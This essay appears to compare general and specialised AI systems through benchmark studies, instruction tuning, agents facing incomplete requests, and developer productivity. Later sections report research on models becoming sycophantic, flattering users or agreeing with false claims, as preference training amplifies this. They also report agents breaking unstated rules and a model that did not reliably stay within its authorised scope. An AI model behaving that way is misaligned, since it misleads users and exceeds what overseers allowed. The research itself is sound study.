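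Developers now routinely combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, then combined them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities the specialists would have given each token. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same procedure, using one of twelve specialists for each prompt, with the aim of keeping each area's best performance from being lost to another. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes averaging the specialists' weights instead. Earlier experiments had found that learning several tasks at once caused some interference, but also that training on maths improved coding.

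These methods lose far less than Armstrong supposed. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the distilled model scored at least 97% as high as each specialist in that specialist's own area, and usually beat it. Results depend on the method, though, and a plain average of the weights scored 40.8 on IFBench, barely above the model's 38.4 before any specialist training. In *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026), distillation improved a merged model's maths and instruction-following but weakened its coding.

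Armstrong's doubt was about joining "very different intelligences", but these specialists are closely related, since they start from the same base model and all read and write text. One commenter on his post asked how a social bot and a stock market predictor should interface, and experiments on merging such similar models don't show how.

### Wei Dai's reply

In the comments on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected to Armstrong's idea. Armstrong was questioning several assumptions, including that a good way to do a particular job is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise. Dai argued that this assumption explains why people specialise in hundreds or thousands of occupations that evolution never prepared them for, such as chemical engineering and programming, and why no species with a specialised intelligence took up those occupations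 first. If the assumption is false, he argued, those facts need another explanation.

Armstrong doubted that evolution was a good comparison. He argued that humans rank low on any measure of intelligence that doesn't use humans as its standard, so their success shows only that a minimum of understanding and planning can achieve a lot. He added that human society became powerful slowly, by building on earlier work. A commenter also pointed out that greater ability seems to keep bringing benefits, even up to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Armstrong replied that abilities that are correlated in humans need not be correlated in AIs.

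Dai's argument is persuasive for jobs that nobody has built a specialist to do, but it applies less to jobs such as chess, where a specialist exists. His example also combines breadth with specialisation, because a chemical engineer starts with a general ability to learn and then spends years focusing it on one field.

### Dividing a finite budget

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more general argument than Armstrong's, based on finite resources. If a system divides resources *E* equally among *n* tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, so a system with the same resources and fewer tasks should do each of them better.

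This is correct if *n* is infinite and nothing learned for one task helps with another. For a finite list of related tasks, the second condition often fails, as the experiments with languages and reinforcement learning showed. The budget also limits specialists, because a hundred separate systems doing a hundred jobs have to share the same energy. The argument is therefore a reason to attempt fewer jobs, but not to give each job its own system. In the formula from Longpre and colleagues, the compute needed for more languages rises almost in proportion to their number, whether one model learns them all or several models divide them up.

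The evidence does give Goldfeder and colleagues some support when a buyer cares about only one job. Longpre and colleagues compared two ways of making a model with 2 billion weights good at one language. Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model was usually better for budgets below 144 billion tokens of text. Training a single-language model from scratch was better above 283 billion, even though the comparison didn't count the cost of making the multilingual model.

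Even then, the best training for a single task may include material from outside it. *To Mix or To Merge* recommends adding some coding and science problems when training a specialist maths model. In its results, the maths specialist beat the science specialist on both science tests, perhaps because those tests depend more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific facts.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with related ones, but they think it highly unlikely that one AI for folding both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either. That seems reasonable, since learning one of these jobs probably helps little with the other. But it doesn't follow that the broad system would lose badly, because a larger model, or one that routes each job to different components, could keep the two mostly separate. They allow for this by noting that a general system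 might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". With that exception, their claim is about how engineers should arrange the inside of a system, and a customer could still buy one system that does both.

### Specialists in nature

Goldfeder and colleagues use ecology to explain why we should expect specialisation. They cite biologists who argue that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Adapting an animal to one way of life often makes it worse at another, so natural selection tends to favour traits that closely fit local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition between AI systems to work similarly, with customers abandoning any model that is too costly or inaccurate for their purposes.

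The comparison with specialised animals describes a small network of fixed size fairly well. A bird has one beak, and a shape that cracks seeds may be poor at catching insects. But a developer can add weights to a model or route different inputs to different parts of it, and a bird has no equivalent option. Selection also favours specialists only while the conditions they depend on last. A bird that can eat only one kind of seed loses its food when the plant dies out, and an AI system built for one kind of office form can fail when the form changes.

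AI systems also compete on more than accuracy at one task. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* notes that a separate model for each area is costly to deploy and maintain, which gives developers a reason to combine specialists they have already paid to train. DeepSeek combines its maths and coding specialists even though it could offer them separately.

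## General and specialised systems compared on the same tasks

Buyers choosing between a general system and a specialised one care mostly about performance and cost. Since 2023, researchers have run several comparisons of the two on the same tasks, and general models have won many of them. How much a win proves depends on the losing "specialist", which was often a general model with something added.

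### What a fair comparison needs

Both systems have to take the same test with the same number of attempts, and the tester has to report what each answer cost. The tester also has to state how much work people put into adapting each system to the test, because there are several stages between a general model and a specialised one:

- A general model used as it is receives the question and nothing else.
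- A general model with task-specific prompting or tools keeps its weights, but somebody has supplied instructions, examples or software for this kind of problem.
- A fine-tuned model has had further training on the task.
- A purpose-built system has a design or training data that its makers chose for the task from the start.

The price of an answer also excludes the cost of training. The maker of a general model can spread that cost over every use customers find for it, while the maker of a specialised system has to recover it from one task.

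ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and separates general models from purpose-built entries to its contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet rules out surrounding a model with software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts settings available to all of a company's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

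These details can change a result greatly, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from settings that improve its memory. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

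### GPT-4 against BloombergGPT

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, trained on a mixture of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4, three earlier general models, and small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The scores below are F1, except in the last row, which gives the percentage of correct answers. The column for earlier general models gives the best score among the three.

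| Task | Earlier general models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular subject | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in contracts | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Finding how named things are related | – | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
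| Multi-step questions about figures | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks for which both have a score. BloombergGPT had beaten the earlier general models on the same four tasks. One of those models, OPT-66B, had a similar number of weights to BloombergGPT, so comparing these two is fairer than comparing BloombergGPT with GPT-4, and the result suggests that training on financial text helped. Li and colleagues think GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. Their results can't show how a model as capable as GPT-4 would have done with Bloomberg's data added, though people often cite GPT-4's wins as proof that specialised training is a waste of money.

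The small models matched GPT-4 on sentiment analysis and beat it at sorting headlines, finding names and finding relations. GPT-4 did best on questions that required several steps of arithmetic. On another set of such questions, it scored 78.0% when asked to reason step by step, compared with 68.9% for the specialised model and 91.2% for human experts.

A conditional random field, an older statistical method for labelling the words in a sentence, was the best at finding names. It scored 82.7 when trained on financial agreements similar to the test documents, but only 17.2 when trained on general text. GPT-4 scored 36.1 without any examples.

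### GPT-4 against Med-PaLM 2

Google's Med-PaLM 2 was a fine-tuned version of PaLM 2, a general language model. It held the record on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) broke that record using GPT-4 and a prompting method they called Medprompt.

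Medprompt searches a collection of practice questions for those most like the new one and gives them to GPT-4, along with their answers and explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier. GPT-4 then answers the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt combines the answers. Nothing in the procedure is specific to medicine, and Nori and colleagues also applied it to exams in law, accounting and electrical engineering. They set aside a fifth of each medical dataset until the end so that they couldn't tune the method to those questions, and GPT-4 did slightly better on them than on the rest.

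GPT-4 with Medprompt answered 90.2% of the MedQA questions correctly (*From Medprompt to o1*, 2024). It made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model, which implies that that model got about 13.4% wrong. Medprompt also needed roughly a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2, which used up to 44 for one question.

Nori and colleagues credit Medprompt with a gain of 9 points, which implies that GPT-4 with simple prompting would have scored about 81%, around 5 points below Med-PaLM 2. They therefore showed that a general model could beat a fine-tuned one when it had good prompting and a stock of solved exam questions. This is useful for a hospital that can't afford fine-tuning, although a multiple-choice exam is a poor guide to how either system would do with patients.

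*From Medprompt to o1* describes how medical pre-training was crucial while language models were small, and how later general models did better without it.

### o3 against o1-ioi

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its own systems, both trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The first, o1-ioi, was adapted from the general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. The second, o3, was a later general model.

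To make o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs and ran them on 256 invented test inputs. It grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups with a learned score and penalties for failed tests, and submitted the best candidates, up to the limit of 50 per problem.

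These are the ratings the systems achieved in simulated contests from the website Codeforces:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 | 93% |
| The same, discarding programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| The full o1-ioi system | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

About three quarters of o1-ioi's improvement over o1 came from a selection procedure that people had designed. o3 scored much higher than o1-ioi without using that procedure. It had learned a similar method during training, writing a slow but simple program and checking its fast program's answers against the slow one's.

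At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it at the 49th percentile. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, which scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

This is good evidence that a model can learn strategies that engineers used to write by hand, but it is weaker evidence for generality. o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the olympiad problems also had more recent training data. A fair test of specialisation would have compared o3 with a second copy given the same amount of extra training, all of it on programming.

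Researchers continued to build specialised systems for these contests after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download, to write large numbers of programs. Their software then grouped the programs by behaviour, ranked them and submitted them in rotation, much as o1-ioi had done. The system reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) goes further and describes both a model and a submission procedure designed for the 2026 olympiad, with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of its answers. In programming, then, a better general model replaced one specialised system, and researchers used a general model to build the next.

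### ARC-AGI-2 in 2026

The same thing happened faster on ARC-AGI-2, which preceded the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and at least two members of the public solved each one.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that Land built alone with AI assistance. The software sends each puzzle to three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Land did not train a model himself. It collects up to 29 answers, 21 of them from GPT-5.2. The models produce some answers by reading the grids as text, some by looking at a slightly distorted picture of them, and some by writing a program that carries out the puzzle's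 rule. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the answers and their reasoning and vote on the best two.

Land wanted the judges to read the reasoning because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more test grids right than a majority vote would have, and judging accounted for 13% of the total cost.

The table shows his result beside others from the same period. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for NVARC, which won the 2025 Kaggle contest, and for Gemini 3 Pro on its own. The other figures are from Land's paper.

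| System | Kind | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's solver | Three general models with task-specific software | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | General model | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | General model with task-specific software | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | General model | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | General model | 33.6% | $0.23 |
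| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 31% | $0.81 |
| NVARC | Purpose-built | 24.0% | $0.20 |

Land counts the 54.0% as the score of a standalone Gemini 3 Pro, but his own table credits it to Poetiq, which had wrapped the model in software of its own. The gain from such software was therefore larger than he suggests, and so was its price. Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro and multiplied the cost by nearly 40. (Land's cost was probably inflated by failed requests to OpenAI's servers. On the public puzzles his solver scored 76.1% at $19.69 each.)

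Gemini 3 Flash scored almost 10 points more than the purpose-built NVARC for about the same price, even though purpose-built systems are supposed to have the advantage when money is short. The comparison is imperfect because NVARC had to run within the contest's strict computing limits and the two systems faced different sets of hidden puzzles, though ARC Prize had calibrated the sets to be equally difficult. Google's price also doesn't show how much it spent on training Gemini.

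ARC Prize announced Land's result on 3 February 2026, when it was the highest on the verified leaderboard. He warned in the same paper that new models were already closing the gap at a fraction of the cost. A later version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think then scored 84.6%. On 9 July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes its cost per puzzle as "negligible". By September a single model from DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash, had matched Land's 72.9%. In November the highest score was 95.8%, by GPT-6.2.

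Land's solver, a specialised system built from software around general models, held the lead for months at most. But its defeat is weak evidence about breadth, because the solver was as broad as the models inside it. Land expects the same software to raise the scores of stronger models too, though by less.

The winners also may not have been working as general models. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a puzzle as rows of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt didn't mention colours or the benchmark. They conclude that puzzles of this kind are well represented in its training data, by accident or on purpose, and that this probably helps the model, though they can't measure how much. A general model trained on thousands of ARC puzzles would be partly specialised for them.

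### Very small specialists

Specialised systems are still clearly smaller and cheaper to run than general ones. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. Its designers built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which a language model has to infer from a string of text. Training it and answering all the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the easier first version, took a little over four hours on one chip.

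Its score fell steeply on the harder version, however.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's small model | 76% | 17% |
| Land's solver | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Cognizant reported its own figures, while ARC Prize ran the other tests on hidden puzzles. That difference in testing is not enough to explain why some scores fell so much more than others. Other tiny systems show the same weakness. Chollet and colleagues describe one, the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and scores 45% on the first version of the test and 8% on the second.

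AlexNot, a program with no neural network, is cheaper still. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it searches for short programs that explain the example grids, and solves 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per attempt. A dollar would pay for over 28,000 attempts, compared with four by Gemini 3 Flash, but AlexNot leaves most of the puzzles unsolved. A person can also read every step of its reasoning. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the pair scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard, so the two must have been solving partly different puzzles.

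The finance results suggest a similar division for routine office work. In 2023, a small fine-tuned model sorted headlines better than GPT-4, and models of that size are cheap enough to run on millions of documents. Current general models would presumably narrow or close the gap in quality, but matching the price would be harder, at least where the categories stay fixed and a company already has plenty of labelled examples.

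### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold is the best-known success of a specialised AI system. DeepMind designed it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. At a blind competition in 2020, the second version came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for many proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned to forecast weather from decades of records, beat a leading physics-based system on most measures in 2023.

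Both systems beat other specialised systems, so neither result compares a specialised system with a general one. The results do show, as Goldfeder and colleagues rightly stress, that a system with a narrow aim can be very valuable. The tasks also differ from finance and medical exams in the data available for training. A language model's training text includes many explanations of how to value a company, but internet text contains little information about the exact position of each atom in an unfamiliar protein. General training therefore helps less with that task, and AlphaFold's designers could train it directly on experimentally measured structures.

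### Sutton's bitter lesson

People who expect general systems to win often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have ended up far ahead of the alternatives. He attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of computing. Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But soon after a typical project ends, much more computing power is available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

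Chess is one of Sutton's examples. He writes that the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive, deep search through possible moves. This dismayed the many researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game.

The chess computer Deep Blue ran on special hardware. Its makers relied less on expert knowledge than their rivals did, but they built it only to play chess. The "general methods" in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" are search and learning, which engineers can apply to one task as easily as to many. Michael Nielsen also reads the essay as a warning against building expert knowledge into a system. Sutton's argument doesn't imply that a chess program would improve if it also learned to write letters.

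o3's victory over o1-ioi fits the essay well, because a learned strategy beat one that people had written. BloombergGPT is a different matter. Its makers trained it by the same general method as other language models and changed only the mixture of text, so its defeat by GPT-4 doesn't test whether built-in expertise is a mistake. It does fit Sutton's point about scale, if Li and colleagues are right that size made the difference.

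His premise does indirectly support breadth. A learning method can use more computing power only if it has enough data to learn from, and one task may not supply enough. Chess programs can generate new games indefinitely by playing themselves, but the supply of financial contracts or medical exam papers is limited. A developer who wants to train a much larger model on such a subject will soon need text from outside it, which will make the model more general.

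Sutton also concedes that human knowledge can help in the short term. Cognizant's grid-reading model, for example, got a respectable score in an afternoon on a single chip. A company that needs a working system this year may care most about the short term.

### When breadth helps

Chollet and colleagues propose two conditions for current reasoning models to reliably automate a kind of task. The model's training data must cover the subject well, and there must be a way to check answers automatically. Programming contests and olympiad mathematics meet both conditions. ARC puzzles apparently do too, although Chollet tried to design a test that nobody could prepare for.

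These conditions also help explain the mixed results in finance. Calculating a company's growth rate from a table takes reading, arithmetic and reasoning, which a model can practise on almost any subject. Choosing which of a fixed set of labels applies to a phrase in a contract depends more on the conventions of the people who wrote the labels, and a model learns those better from a few thousand examples than from broad training. Breadth should therefore help most on tasks that combine several common skills, or that have too few examples to train a specialised model.

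Generality also helps when the task changes. A company using the conditional random field to find names would have to collect new examples and retrain the model whenever its documents changed.

The contests provide only limited evidence about the future of specialised systems. Chollet and colleagues expect AI companies to absorb general-purpose versions of the software that people now wrap around their models. They also expect the best accuracy on particular tasks to keep coming from specialised knowledge and answer checks built for those tasks. Results from the programming olympiads have matched both predictions so far. o3 learned to do what o1-ioi's engineers had written by hand, and other engineers then wrote new procedures for newer models.

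## How a general model is directed at a user's problem

A programming contest states its problem exactly and checks every answer automatically. Most people who use a general model type a sentence or two, with no automatic check, and hope the model will work on what they meant. A model that could solve someone's problem can still fail that person by working on a different one. If a shopkeeper asks for a shorter version of her lease and gets an essay on the history of leases, the model's legal knowledge hasn't helped her. The complaint that general systems lack focus is about which problem a model works on, so high contest scores don't refute it.

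### Why a text predictor may not answer

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues. On the internet, an answer often follows a question, but so does another question, as in an exam paper or a list of writing exercises. A model trained only on prediction may therefore continue the text of a request instead of carrying it out.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give examples of GPT-3 failing to follow instructions. When they asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. They picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour. GPT-3 did have the ability to respond correctly, since it answered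 the programming question about half the time and did better with more careful prompting. A few-shot prompt, for example, begins with several requests and good responses to them, so that the most likely continuation is another good response.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning builds this habit into the model's weights by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with good responses. Developers usually follow it with training on human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used both to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

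OpenAI began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good responses to requests, some of which came from its customers and some of which the contractors made up. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these requests and their responses. The model was still predicting text, but in this text a response always followed the request.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a winner. The researchers used the pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a number, *r*. They fitted it so that

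probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%.

In the last step, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's weights to increase

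r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

p_new is the probability the model now gives to the response, and p_old is the probability it gave before this step. The second term penalizes drift from the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the algorithm could push the model towards strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

The training reduced performance on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on some of them.

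### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion weights. Contractors judged the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% against GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

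The tuning took much less computing than the original training. The final training of the largest InstructGPT used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. This comparison covers only computing, not the contractors' pay.

The small model won mostly because it attempted what people had asked for. It can't have won by knowing more, since it did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a raw text predictor lacks focus, and that a developer can greatly improve its focus for little money.

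GPT-3 continued questions instead of answering them because its makers had trained it to continue text. A narrow model trained only to predict the text of leases might do the same with a tenant's question, so GPT-3's behavior is not evidence that breadth causes the problem. Breadth may even have helped with the tuning. More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, but InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages, although it sometimes replied in English. It also answered questions about code, even though code was very rare in that data.

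The choice of tuning tasks mattered a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, although it was tuned on only a few tens of thousands of examples. Public collections favour tasks that a computer can score, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

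### Requests that leave things out

OpenAI told its contractors to guess what each user wanted and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. Real users often send unclear prompts. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing information into four kinds: the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. "Book a reasonable flight" leaves out the budget, for example, and "Send the report to the team" doesn't identify the team.

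Pu and colleagues measured how missing details affect AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. They took tasks that agents could complete, deleted one or two important details, and ran the agents again with and without a way to ask a simulated user for help. The figures below show the percentage of tasks in one group that each of three models completed at least once in three attempts.

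| Model | One detail missing | Same, able to ask | Two details missing | Same, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |

All three models scored 100% with the full instructions, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three could do. They also deliberately chose many deletions that had made agents fail, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how often ordinary requests go wrong. The recovery is more informative, because the agents could already do the tasks and a short answer from the user restored much of their performance. GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few. Vague wording could also be worse than missing information, because an agent that reads "the file" may confidently pick the wrong one, while an agent with no mention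 of a file may notice that it needs to ask.

Missing constraints are harder to fix. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an unclear or missing goal, context or constraint. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and obeyed the task's rules.

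When the goal was unclear, the share of finished tasks fell by 57.2 percentage points. That overstates the harm, because nobody answered the agents' questions, and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. Unclear context made the agents use about 66,600 more tokens per run, without improving success. When the constraints were unclear, the share of finished tasks fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73 points.

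Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would let them complete much of the unfinished work but prevent few of the rule violations, presumably because an agent seldom asks about a rule it doesn't know exists. Some of the 73 points are a little unfair to the agents, since the test held them to rules that nobody had told them. But users also expect assistants to follow unstated rules, such as not opening the payroll files when asked to tidy a shared folder. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

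Researchers can train models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models with ordinary instruction tuning often commit to one reading of an ambiguous request. Telling the models to ask didn't solve this, because they then either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to help. Li, Wu and Meng instead rewarded a model for each question according to how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer, and added a bonus or penalty depending on whether the request was ambiguous.

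*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about incomplete programming tasks. Agents using its questions solved 36.8% of the tasks, about as many as with GPT-5's questions. The model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Beyond a certain point, more questions often stopped helping or made the results worse.

### Ratings and usefulness

Preference training can only direct a model toward what raters reward, and the raters are usually not the people with the problem. OpenAI's contractors had to guess what each customer meant, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged so much partly because they had told the contractors to reward caution about uncertain claims. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball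 at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

A user's own ratings can mislead too. Sycophantic models tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people talked to models about personal matters. They trusted a sycophantic model more than a less flattering one, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. A developer who treats users' wish to return as proof of usefulness will train models to be more sycophantic.

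Preference training can also turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a model that almost always agrees. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that the model starts out giving each response equally often and that the reward model matches the raters' preferences exactly. If training finds the best solution to the formula with the penalty β, the odds that the model agrees become 1.5^(1/β) to 1. When β is 1, the model agrees 60% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer agreement. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it agrees 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a more general result, that sycophancy increases when sycophantic responses are over-represented among those with high rewards.

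It is less clear whether real preference data has this bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections and found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often came where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which traces three families of open models through their training, reports that an earlier stage, fine-tuning on example responses, generally produced the largest single increase in flattering and evasive replies. On a separate test of giving way to wrong answers in mathematics and medicine, all three families were below their base models after this stage, but the finished models were above them.

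Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that this count doesn't separate how strongly the objection influences the model from how firmly the model held its original answer, and that later training mostly changes that firmness.

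Ratings alone don't fully explain why models flatter, but the finished models are still more sycophantic than the raw text predictors they came from. Narrowing a model's subject wouldn't prevent this, because a chatbot that only discussed marriage could learn to flatter from the same kinds of examples and ratings.

### What developers and companies have gained

Programming is a good place to look for the practical effects of poor focus, because developers adopted AI early and their software records each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group was less likely to be using AI privately.

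Developers who adopted every kind of tool in the study, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of related changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two only work in fixed proportions. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

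Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on checking and releasing it. If both start at 1, then Y is 1. Raising A to 2.8, the same increase as in commits, raises Y to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to no more than 1.26. If human effort also doubled, Y would be about 2.27.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the main code. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for changes that affected the whole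 company, is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. They are less sure of the size of this effect than of its direction.

The company was nearly ideal for AI tools, with many new projects and no limit on spending, so other firms should probably expect less. He and his colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The developers hadn't, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But a count of pull requests doesn't measure the value of the extra code.

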